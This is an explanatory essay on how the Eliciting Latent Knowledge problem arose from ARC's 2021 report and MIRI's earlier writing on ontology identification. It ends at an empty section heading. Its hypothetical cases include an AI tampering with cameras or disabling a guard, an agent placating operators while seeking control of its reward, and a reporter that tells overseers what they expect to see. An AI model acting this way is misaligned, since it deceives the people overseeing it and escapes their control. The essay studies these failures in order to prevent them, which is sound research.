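# How the Eliciting Latent Knowledge Problem Came out of Theory without Experiments

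## The problem that the 2021 report posed

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. A trained AI model often infers facts about the world that it uses for its predictions but does not output. These facts are its latent knowledge. The abstract of Paul Christiano's talk *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video. Such a model may infer where objects are and how fast they are moving, because that helps it predict the frame correctly. ELK is the problem of training a model to truthfully report what it has inferred, including on matters that people cannot check.

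The problem's name and standard formulation date from December 2021, when Christiano, Cotra and Xu set it out at length in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. According to the profile *Paul Christiano* by METR, a research organisation that began as a project of ARC, Christiano has a doctorate from the computer science theory group at UC Berkeley and previously ran the language model alignment team at the AI company OpenAI. He left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and was ARC's only member when he announced it that April in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021). ARC had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, by the time it posted *ARC is hiring*, when it was seeking one or two more for early 2022. Ajeya Cotra worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and collaborated on the writing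 of the report.

The report contains no experiments. Its authors describe how an imagined model might work internally, then reason about what a given training method would produce. One appendix does this in some detail for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules, but the authors used its pseudocode only for argument and did not run it. In its hiring notice, ARC described its work as almost always "theoretical research with pen and paper", because it could nearly always rule an algorithm out without testing it. The subject was still ordinary machine learning, and the authors expected to run experiments later, once they had a method they could not rule out on paper.

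### Terms from machine learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, engineers need a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the model's outputs are on a set of examples. They usually lower the loss by *gradient descent*, which computes the direction in which changing each parameter would reduce the loss, moves every parameter a small step that way, and repeats. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size, each round replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$.

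*Generalization* is how the trained model behaves on inputs that were not among the training examples. The loss does not measure this, so two functions that agree on every training example have the same loss, however much they differ on other inputs. Which one gradient descent finds depends on the *inductive bias* of the network's design and training procedure, which may, for instance, favor simpler functions. Most of the difficulty of ELK arises because the loss does not determine how the model generalizes.

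A *Bayes net* represents the world as variables joined by arrows. An arrow from "a robber enters" to "the alarm sounds" means that the probability of the alarm depends on whether a robber enters. Each variable has a set of probabilities for every setting of the variables that point to it, and together these determine the probability of every possible combination. *Inference* means setting some variables to their observed values and computing the probabilities of the rest. Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets as a simplified model of how both the AI and the human think. They do not believe that real networks are this tidy, but they argue that a network might reason like this at least some of the time, and that a training method meant to work in general should not fail on so simple a case.

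### The SmartVault

The report's running example is the SmartVault, an invented security system. It is a building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators that can stop very sophisticated thieves if operated in the right combination. The owner does not know how to operate them and can only watch the room through a camera, so the owner has an AI operate the actuators.

The core of this AI is the *predictor*. It takes in the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault could carry out, and it predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People judge whether these predicted videos look good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure, which can be pictured as brute force, then goes through many action sequences, and the vault executes the one whose predicted video scores highest. A person could follow some of these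 sequences, but many are far too complicated. This doesn't seem to matter much, since a person can still look at the predicted result.

But the score depends only on the video, not on the diamond itself. A plan that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal or tampers with the camera scores as well as one that keeps the thief out. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an explanation for lay readers by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the example of taping a photograph of the diamond to the front of the lens. No part of the system needs to have the goal of losing the diamond for this to happen. The search returns whichever plan scores best, and it will return one that fools the camera if that is easier than stopping the thief.

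Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to add more cameras, perhaps some that watch the others, or to send a guard to look, but they do not want to rely on these checks. A clever enough plan might defeat all the sensors at once, and in the worst case the vault's AI incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself. They also dislike that the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system. Doing without this kind of AI would avoid the risk, but if such systems turn out to be very effective, somebody will probably build one anyway.

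Their alternative starts from the observation that the predictor already seems to know about the tampering. Suppose a plan swaps the diamond for a glass copy, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a bright stone on the pedestal. To get that right after a complicated sequence of events, it must somehow have worked out that a copy would be there. If people could learn that from the predictor, they would reject the plan, even without understanding how the swap worked.

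The report therefore adds a second output, called the *reporter*, to the predictor. The predictor is assumed to first work out what is happening and then turn the result into a video. The reporter draws on the same understanding, but it takes a question in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", and produces an answer. The natural first idea for training it is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that events are simple and any tampering is obvious, have people label these scenes with the right answers, and train the reporter to match the labels. The hope is that the reporter will then generalize to scenes that people cannot judge. The report considers this plausible on its face, because the predictor already understands the scene, and the easiest way to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

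### Two reporters with the same score

That hope can fail because at least two quite different reporters fit the labels.

The owner wants the *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. The predictor may, for example, have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the owner thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". To say where the diamond is, the direct translator searches the points for the diamond and checks which of the owner's three descriptions covers its location, without using what the camera shows.

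The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage, including forecast footage, from the predictor. It works out what a person would believe after seeing them and gives that as its answer. In Bayes net terms, it does inference in the human's net, whereas the direct translator maps the predictor's net onto the human's.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the two diverge. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes for the question "Is the diamond in the room?", and every label is correct.

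| Scene | Number in training | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 7,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief carries the diamond off in full view | 2,500 | no | no | no |
| A thief leaves an obvious paper cut-out in its place | 500 | no | no | no |
| A perfect glass copy replaces the diamond | 0 | none | no | yes |

Both reporters score 10,000 out of 10,000. Their loss is the same, so nothing in the data steers gradient descent toward either one. They give opposite answers on the glass copy, where the direct translator is right.

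Suppose the vault has two possible plans. Plan A bolts the doors, and the predictor gives it a 90% chance of ending with a video of the diamond on its pedestal. Plan B swaps the diamond for the glass copy, and the predictor gives it a 99% chance of ending with a video that looks perfect. An owner who judges by video alone picks B. If the reporter is a direct translator, the owner learns that B loses the diamond and picks A. If the reporter is a human simulator, it tells the owner that the diamond is in the room, and the owner picks B. In one way, the owner is then worse off than with no reporter at all, because the reporter falsely confirms what the video shows.

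Endlessly many functions fit any finite set of labels, but this is not usually a problem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sets aside reporters that answer correctly unless the year is 2022 and then say "banana", because ordinary methods of keeping a model simple should rule them out. The human simulator is harder to rule out because it is not contrived. People produced the labels by looking at footage and forming a belief, so a function that looks at footage and computes a person's belief is in some sense the most accurate account of where the labels came from. A capable predictor will also have learned a good deal about people anyway.

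*ARC's first technical report*, the note in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Other researchers had described much the same difficulty in the preceding decade, often calling it ontology identification.

### Why wrong labels make it worse

With perfect labels, the two reporters tie. Suppose instead that ten of the 500 thieves with paper cut-outs fooled the people labelling those scenes, who wrote "yes". The direct translator correctly answers "no" in all ten cases, but training counts these answers as ten errors in 10,000 because they don't match the labels. The human simulator predicts that a person would be fooled and answers "yes", so its score stays perfect, which gives it an advantage under gradient descent.

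Collecting more scenes of the same kind does not help. With a million scenes and the same rate of labelling mistakes, the direct translator is marked wrong on a thousand scenes and the human simulator still on none. This holds only if the mistakes are systematic. No reporter can predict when a labeller will hit the wrong key at random, so random mistakes penalize both equally. The harm comes from mistakes that depend on how the scene looks, which are the kind that good tampering produces.

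Christiano and colleagues discuss several remedies in an appendix. The trainers could penalize an answer only where a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better. They could also train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, so that people abstain from labeling doubtful cases. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would probably leave no errors in the set. If a handful of labels determined which of the two reporters training produced, the trainers might be able to identify those labels by their unusual influence on training, then recheck or drop them.

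None of this is worked out in much detail, and the main text assumes error-free labels throughout. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an earlier writer on alignment, had treated faulty labels as close to the central problem. But the reasons for starting with perfect labels seem good. Even perfect labels only produce a tie between the direct translator and the human simulator, so cleaning the data cannot be sufficient. And if somebody found a training method that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would still do so with some small number of errors, though how small is hard to say before anybody has the method.

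### Plain questions

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) announcement of a contest held soon after the report appeared, describes the goal as roughly getting models to answer honestly those "straightforward" questions whose right answer is unambiguous and known to the model. The report calls this the narrow version of ELK. It does not require a model that can explain everything it knows. For example, the reporter has to answer honestly when asked whether a thief quickly swapped the diamond for a fake, but if a thief replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, any answer about whether it is still the same diamond is acceptable.

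Narrow ELK requires a reporter to reveal when the ordinary explanation of why things look normal is false, but not to explain what happened instead. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he answers "7" because tiny machines in his brain tipped the balance. The report still accepts "it was random" as an answer to why he said 7, because a person would have expected to hear no more than that about the chemistry of neurons anyway. Now suppose Alice asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced the relevant part of Bob's brain makes him say "Paris". The explanation "because he learned it in school" is then false, and a reporter that gives it has failed.

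Christiano and colleagues think this might be enough for safety. If people can be sure that they are alive and well, and that the world is as it appears on camera, they can leave the hard questions about what they want to their later, wiser selves. The weak point is slow persuasion. An advertisement could be crafted so well that it changes a viewer's values five years later without contradicting anything the viewer could check, and Christiano and colleagues concede that narrow ELK would not flag it. They sketch another way to handle such cases but leave open whether it would work.

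### When a model "knows"

All of this depends on what "know" means. The report gives no formal definition, but it offers a set of informal tests, which apply to the glass copy roughly as follows.

- The question is about something definite in the world, here the whereabouts of the diamond, and its meaning is clear in this scene and in all the relevant training scenes.
- The two candidate answers are far apart. "In the room" and "gone" are.
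- The thing asked about has effects that can be observed, and people roughly understand them.
- The model understands how people use the words, and would answer correctly in cases where people could tell, if that lowered its loss.
- The thing asked about matters to the model's original task, so that the best prediction would have been different had the diamond been elsewhere.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the diamond, and the model predicts well because of it.
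- In this particular scene, that same feature is what makes the prediction come out right.

If a model passes all of these tests and still answers "in the room", *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats that as compelling evidence that the training method has failed. It does not claim that knowledge always requires passing the tests, or that anyone could run them on an actual network. It allows that a case might pass every test and still be disputable, and it leaves the final decision to human judgment.

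The tests still draw some useful distinctions. Suppose the tampering replaces the live picture with a loop of old footage. The diamond's location then no longer affects what the camera shows, so the predictor could forecast the video perfectly without knowing whether the diamond is in the room. But it would have to know that the picture is a loop, so the question "Is the camera showing what is really happening?" passes the tests, while "Is the diamond in the room?" may not. A truthful answer to the first question would be enough for the owner to reject the plan.

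The problem's central term, knowledge, has no definition, but working on the problem still seems legitimate when the aim is to reject proposals. The failures in the report are crude. The model predicts the consequences of a theft and denies the theft, which hardly any theory of knowledge would excuse. Accepting a proposal is harder to justify without a definition, because someone would have to say that the model does not know any of its remaining wrong answers to be wrong, and the tests do not settle that. The report replies that reaching the point where "did it really know?" is even debatable would already be a great advance.

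### The price of an answer

The last condition is that every solution must be competitive with the report's "unaligned benchmark", the model $M_\theta$ with loss $\mathcal{L}$ that engineers would have trained if they had not cared about honest answers. A solution has to supply a modified model $M^{+}_{\theta}$, which has the same inputs and outputs but can also answer a question $Q$ in natural language, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The trained model must run in a similar time, and its loss must be about as low as the benchmark's when nobody asks it a question. It must also not give an answer $A$ that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer $A'$.

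The condition exists because developers compete. If honest answers made a system ten times as expensive, or much less capable, some developers would do without them. The condition also rules out what might otherwise be the most natural solution, in which people and their AI assistants study the world until they understand everything the predictor understands, and then label the difficult scenes correctly. Perhaps they could do this eventually, but gradient descent may find a good predictor with far less work than people would need to understand it, and producing the labels would then be more expensive than training the predictor.

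The authors wanted a method that meets all these conditions however the trained model thinks, not only in the cases that seem likely, but they did not have one. When ARC opened the contest, it wrote that for every training strategy it had thought of so far, it could describe a case in which the model would give plainly bad answers to straightforward questions "despite knowing better".

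## Ontology identification before ELK

Ontology identification is the problem of matching the concepts in an AI's model of the world to the concepts people use. In this literature, an *ontology* is the set of things a model treats as existing, such as atoms, rooms or people, and the states they can be in. The problem first came up as a question about goals. A programmer might define an AI's goal in terms of one ontology, and the AI might later switch to a better one in which the old definition refers to nothing. Someone then has to work out what the goal means in the new ontology, preferably before the AI acts on that goal.

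Most of the early texts came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that was called the Singularity Institute until 2013.

### De Blanc's map between two models

The earliest write-up of the problem that Christiano and colleagues know of is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc imagines an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the programmer writes the goal in terms of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent can't plan toward its goal until it has a way to evaluate states of the new model.

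An easy way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about physics. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximizing a reward that arrives as one of its inputs. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about changes in the world, and the reward is only a proxy, which the agent may try to manipulate.

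De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead, and works this out for a simple kind of model called a *finite state model*, which has a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving from every state to every other. Another matrix, $A$, holds the probability of each reading in each state.

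The programmer has defined a utility function $U$ on the states of the old model, $O_0$. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each state of the new model, $O_1$, to a probability distribution over states of $O_0$. The utility of a new state is then the average of $U$ under that distribution. To find a good $\phi$, de Blanc adapts *bisimulation*, an idea from computer science in which each of two systems can simulate the other. This requires a second map from old states to new ones, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse. If the maps are good, translating a new state into the old model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give about the same prediction as taking the action in the new model directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

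De Blanc measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(P\|Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln (P_i/Q_i)$, which is zero if the approximation $Q$ matches the true distribution $P$ and infinite if $Q$ rules out something that $P$ allows. With the divergences summed over the columns of each matrix, the best pair of maps minimizes

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}).$$

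(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, but the matrices then have the wrong dimensions, and de Blanc's own explanation fits the version above.)

The paper's one example is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places in a row, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five places. De Blanc wrote both models out by hand and ran a hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements until none helps. The program got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

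| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | Value under the old goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. However, no four-place model can exactly match a five-place one. Suppose the agent steps right from place 2. In the new model it always arrives at place 3. In the old model it also arrives at place 3, but the map back gives old place 3 only a 28.3% chance of being new place 3, and a 71.5% chance of being new place 4. The formula's penalty for this error is $-\ln 0.283$, or about 1.26. A step right from place 4 has no penalty, since it ends at the right end in both models.

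De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large ontologies, and that the paper is meant to open the subject. The method also has a more basic weakness that matters for ELK. Christiano and colleagues point out that if somebody has tampered with the sensors so that one state of the world looks to a person like another, the formula favors mapping the first state to the second, because this reproduces exactly what the person would expect to see.

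A small invented example shows this. The vault's owner has a model with two states, "diamond on the pedestal" and "pedestal bare". The AI's model has a third state, "glass copy on the pedestal", and all three states persist whatever anyone does. The camera shows a bright stone for both the diamond and the copy. If $\phi$ maps the copy to "pedestal bare", the owner's model rules out the bright stone that the camera is certain to show, so the divergence is infinite. The best-scoring map therefore takes the copy to "diamond on the pedestal", and the owner's utility function rates the copy as highly as the diamond, which is the mistake the human simulator makes.

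As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, de Blanc never claimed a method that works in the worst case. The corridor program shows that a paper on this subject could include a computation in 2011, but it provides no evidence about trained models. De Blanc specified both ontologies in full, and the program learned only the map between them from data.

### Counting diamond

The next text, by Nate Soares of MIRI, treats ontology identification as part of the larger question of how to say precisely what it would mean for an agent to do well in the real world. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents it as the fifth of six reports on the institute's research agenda.

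*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) starts from Hutter's framework, in which an agent's score is the total reward it observes. If the reward came whenever the video input contained smiling human faces, a very capable agent would probably put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. Its operators could penalize it whenever they noticed such an attempt, but Soares expects that it would then placate them while looking for a way to take permanent control of the reward. Better sensors do not remove the problem either, because the agent pursues the intended goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward, which nobody can guarantee.

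Soares supports this last point with an experiment, though not one on a trained model. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would oscillate. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares also mentions that programs approximating AIXI had produced interesting results, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

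The conclusion is that an agent's score should depend on what happens, regardless of what the agent observes. To show why this is hard, Soares picks a goal that seems as objective as possible, the amount of diamond in the world. If $N(t)$ is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms at time $t$, the score is $\int N(t)\,dt$. But in Hutter's framework the environment is an arbitrary computer program plus a record of the agent's actions and observations. Calculating $N(t)$ requires finding the atoms in that program. Soares thinks any detailed model of a world with diamonds plausibly has some structure that roughly corresponds to atoms, though the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. Soares cites de Blanc's paper as a preliminary look at the problem, which he calls open.

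Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, made the diamond example into a standard exercise that year on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks for a program that would fill the universe with as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on an unimaginably large computer. The exercise removes two commonly cited obstacles, the complexity of human values and the slowness of computers. Nobody could write the program even without them, which suggests to Yudkowsky that they are only part of what makes alignment hard. Even the definition of diamond had to be corrected. An early version of the page had each carbon atom bonded to three others, which would have led an agent to make graphite, until a reader asked whether the number should be four.

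Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* divides the difficulty into two parts. The programmers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and so may not know what a carbon atom really is. Or they may know what diamond is but be unable to find it in the agent's model.

The second difficulty is easier to see with AIXI-tl, a finite version of AIXI that considers every program below a certain length and running time as a possible explanation of its inputs. Suppose one of these programs predicts the agent's webcam extremely well. The programmers know that its output is a stream of webcam data, but they don't know what anything inside the program means. In Yudkowsky's most extreme example, the program simulates a whole universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and then predicts the webcam's next bits. To count real diamonds, someone would have to decode that universe,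 find the civilization, decode its thoughts, and hope that it had worked out how much diamond there was outside the simulation.

An obvious response is to restrict the agent to models that people can read. Yudkowsky therefore imagines programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei or quantum mechanics. They build an agent, AIXI-atomic, that considers only universes made of classical atoms. All its models use the same format, in which a carbon atom is written as a 6 followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. Counting diamond is then trivial, since the program looks for a 6 followed by exactly four 6s.

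Then the agent encounters evidence for quantum physics. People would want it to conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and to go on making diamonds. But every universe it can consider is made of classical atoms. The simplest one that fits the evidence contains a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent now tries to increase the amount of diamond outside that computer.

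Yudkowsky observes that an agent would behave the same way if it could believe in quantum universes but its utility function found no carbon atoms there and returned zero. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.999999999 to a quantum universe and one in a billion to the universe with the giant computer. Plan A turns a mountain of coal into diamond. Plan B does nothing useful here, but if the giant computer exists, the plan would add a single diamond-bonded atom to the universe outside it. Plan A scores zero because its diamond is not made of fundamental atoms. Plan B has an expected score of one billionth, so the agent chooses B.

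The agent should have attached its old goal to the corresponding things in the new model, which Yudkowsky calls *utility rebinding*. Yudkowsky thought nobody had even a candidate formula for this, so de Blanc's map evidently did not count. One difficulty is that a new ontology reveals cases the old one could not describe. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon for making diamonds. Yudkowsky's own definition accepts any number of neutrons, but only somebody who already knew about neutrons could have written it. Yudkowsky compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which share some parts of a human mind and lack others. Such questions depend on what people value, so a purely technical formula may be unable to answer them.

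An agent that asks its programmers still has to find them in its model, and if its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, the same problem comes up again.

According to the page, a practical agent would think about an airplane in terms of wings when doing aerodynamics and in terms of atoms when doing chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it found new laws of physics, and a goal tied to the old representation would already have failed by then. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, goes further and treats "ontology identification" as an umbrella term for many problems of differing difficulty. One broad group involves changes in how finely a model divides the world.

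The main objection appeared in comments under the Arbital page. A reader thought the difficulty was an artifact of the diamond example, which tempts people to write down a model of the world and define diamond within it, even though everyone already agreed that this approach was a dead end for real AI. The reader argued that an agent that had learned from its perceptions what a programmer is could use the same mechanism to find programmers after its physics changed. The reader added that everyone at MIRI they had discussed this with fell back on some subtler justification, which the reader had not seen fully worked out in public. Christiano commented under the diamond maximizer page that it was a good example to have at hand, but he doubted that it was much easier than the real problem.

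The objection seems right about the story of AIXI-atomic, which depends on programmers fixing the ontology in advance. It is less convincing about the difficulty of finding diamond in a model that nobody can read. The objection also assumes that an agent that learns a concept from examples will learn the intended one.

### Pointing at a strawberry

Yudkowsky questions that assumption in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. The task is to get an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. One person places various objects on the pedestal, and a second person presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The AI is supposed to learn from the button what a strawberry is.

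But the button press comes at the end of a long chain of causes. Somebody grew a strawberry, the first person put it on the pedestal, the second person saw it and judged it to be a strawberry, and her hand moved. The people want the AI to learn about the fruit, but the training data record button presses. A concept later in the chain fits the data at least as well, because it already accounts for the earlier steps. If one of the objects is a good plastic imitation, then "whatever makes her think it is a strawberry" predicts the label and "strawberry" does not. Suppose she slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. An AI trained to predict the labels as well as possible should then learn that presses are more likely when there is a peel on the floor. The concept that fits best is "whatever makes the button go down", and an AI that pursued it might build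 a small robot to press the button.

The danger may stay hidden for a long time. An AI that understands fruit but not people has only the intended concept available, so it will pass every test. The better-fitting concept becomes available once the AI understands the second person's psychology, and by then the AI may be much more capable.

Yudkowsky considers several remedies. The AI could stick closely to what happened in training, for example by getting the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. It could ask people which concept they meant, but it would have to ask in words. If it tested whether a plastic strawberry counts by putting one on the pedestal, the button would go down, wrongly confirming that it does. Or the training algorithm could forbid any concept that depends on the second person's mind, though Yudkowsky worries that the AI would then learn some very complicated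 property of the object on the pedestal that in effect contains a model of her reactions. The page still says researchers might be able to handle this with machine learning, perhaps by limiting the complexity of the strawberry concept.

It also outlines a toy experiment, which should include a simulated labeler who makes regular mistakes and should let the AI press the button itself. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes a similar test, where an algorithm would have to pursue the real object even though it could fool its own senses. Neither page reports that anyone had run such a test.

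Christiano and colleagues regard the strawberry problem as essentially the human simulator counterexample. They differ from Yudkowsky mainly about which part to work on first. Yudkowsky stresses both faulty labels and the fact that the labeler is herself part of the world that the AI models. Christiano and colleagues are more concerned that training may favor a model of a human because it is simpler than a translation. They describe the underlying problem as the same and the disagreement as a different prediction about where work will be most productive.

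### Environmental goals and pointers

Two later statements of the problem moved closer to the form it took in ELK.

Jessica Taylor and others at MIRI wrote about *generalizable environmental goals*, the problem of defining a reward that depends on the environment rather than on the agent's observations of it. The term describes the result Soares wanted but doesn't specify a method. One possible method is to match the AI's concepts to human ones. Christiano and colleagues see ELK as another, because a person who can get truthful answers about the vault can reward the AI for keeping the diamond. Taylor and colleagues also suggested learning a measure of distance between possible worlds. Under this measure, a world should change only slowly over time, and nearby worlds should respond similarly to every input. Christiano and colleagues sympathized with the intuition but could not turn it into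 a promising approach to ELK.

The *pointers problem*, posed by the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth, is to find which functions of the environment, or of another model, if any, correspond to the variables in an agent's model that the agent never observes directly. A person who cares about a diamond cares about such a variable, since the person only ever sees light. Wentworth's question is more open than Soares's because it allows for a human concept with no counterpart in the AI's model. Christiano and colleagues consider the pointers problem essentially equivalent to ontology identification, with a framing about midway between the older discussions and ELK. They agree with Wentworth that the pointers problem makes up most of *outer alignment*, the task of finding an objective that people would be happy for an AI to pursue.

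ARC's appendix takes two problem statements and one proposed method from these sources. It cites no result from a trained model in either.

### What ARC credited to MIRI

In that appendix, Christiano and colleagues write that readers who find ELK important should give "significant epistemic credit" to researchers at MIRI, who were interested in the problem long before the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was. For ontology identification, they cite work by de Blanc and by Soares, as well as Yudkowsky's Arbital page. Of these, only de Blanc reports having run a program on the problem. ARC described its main contribution as a collection of possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems hard and important. The appendix names three differences from the earlier work.

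ARC asks for less than earlier writers, who often wanted a translation good enough to judge strange new situations, including the equivalents of carbon-14 and chimpanzees. Narrow ELK covers only the plain cases. A related problem, *model splintering*, is how to extend a translation that already works in plain cases, which ARC deliberately leaves aside. This division seems sensible, because the corridor, the plastic strawberry and the glass copy all show that a method can go wrong before any edge case comes up.

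ARC also considers a single model trained by gradient descent, whereas de Blanc and Yudkowsky considered an agent whose ontology changes as it learns. Christiano and colleagues think this difference is mostly one of framing, although ARC's version makes the discussion more concrete and may suggest new approaches. But the difference does change the form of a solution, because de Blanc needed a formula relating two models that were both open to inspection, while ARC needs a training procedure that produces the right reporter for a predictor whose internals nobody has interpreted.

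Finally, ARC is less confident that the predictor contains anything people would recognize as a model of the world. ARC thinks a deep mismatch in physics, like the one that defeats AIXI-atomic, is a useful mental picture but not very likely to occur. If it did, ARC expects that people could probably keep up by doing ordinary science, and that the right translation would be relatively easy to pick out. ARC can also imagine an AI that forecasts society from alien principles about how ideas spread, without ever considering what individual people believe. It is "by far most worried" about messy mismatches that fit no such description. Its example is existing large language models, in which researchers could recognize some of the internal structure but not a good deal of the rest.

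Christiano and colleagues did not know whether ontology identification made up 50% of the remaining difficulty in ELK or 5%. Partly because of this doubt, they dropped "narrow ontology identification", a name they had considered for the report. After talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI, they decided that the focus had shifted too far and that a new term would mean more to people in machine learning. They kept the old name for the special case in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model, such as a Bayes net, and the main challenge is to match that model to the human's. The rest of ELK concerns predictors that do something more complicated, such as learning or pursuing goals of their own while they run.

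## Inaccessible information and the limits of amplification

The writers at MIRI came to ontology identification by asking how to define an AI's goal. Christiano came to it through his work at OpenAI in 2018 on ways to train AI systems for tasks whose results people cannot judge. The ideas behind ELK grew out of his attempts to work out where these methods would fail.

### Amplification and debate

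Training a model requires a way to score its outputs. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can score the labels on a set of photographs. But nobody can reliably judge an economic policy or a plan for securing a large computer network, except perhaps by waiting for years. Developers might then settle for something they can measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a capable model might learn to raise that measurement by manipulating the users.

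*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification* for such tasks. A person, $H$, breaks a hard question into subquestions, has several copies of the model in training, $X$, answer them, and combines the results. $X$ then learns to predict the answers of this team, $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. At first $X$ answers at random, so the team does no better than $H$ alone. Once $X$ has learned to copy $H$'s simple answers, the copies can help $H$ answer slightly harder questions, which $X$ then learns to answer too.

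For example, nobody needs to read all of a hundred-page design to find its largest risks. A person could ask a different assistant about each chapter, and each assistant could base its answer on what others found on each page. If training goes well, the final model approximates the judgment of an enormous team of people organized this way.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a related method. Two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. Training rewards each agent for winning. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to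 follow this one line of argument, because each agent has a reason to find the best objection to the other. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

To see how far a weak judge could get, Irving and colleagues replace the person with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, so that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. With perfect play, Alice can win exactly when

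$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1,$$

where she chooses $x_0, x_2$ and so on, and Bob chooses the rest. If the number of moves may also grow polynomially, such debates can settle every question in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can work out with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially long. Say Alice claims that there are 78,498 primes below one million. She must also say how many of them are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. After about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test.

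This result allows the agents unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later described debates that favor the side with the correct answer even when that side has limited computing time. A more important restriction for ELK is that the agents must be able to reveal evidence that cannot be a lie. In the 2018 paper's example, two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

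Both 2018 papers report small experiments. The amplification experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and the model learned them almost as quickly as it did when trained on the correct answers. A hand-written algorithm broke up the questions in place of a person, and the amplification paper notes that the results don't show whether people can break up the questions they care about. In the debate experiment, two agents revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier, whose accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The doubts that led to ELK were about what happens when the model has learned things that no helper knows, which neither experiment tested.

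### What the helpers do not know

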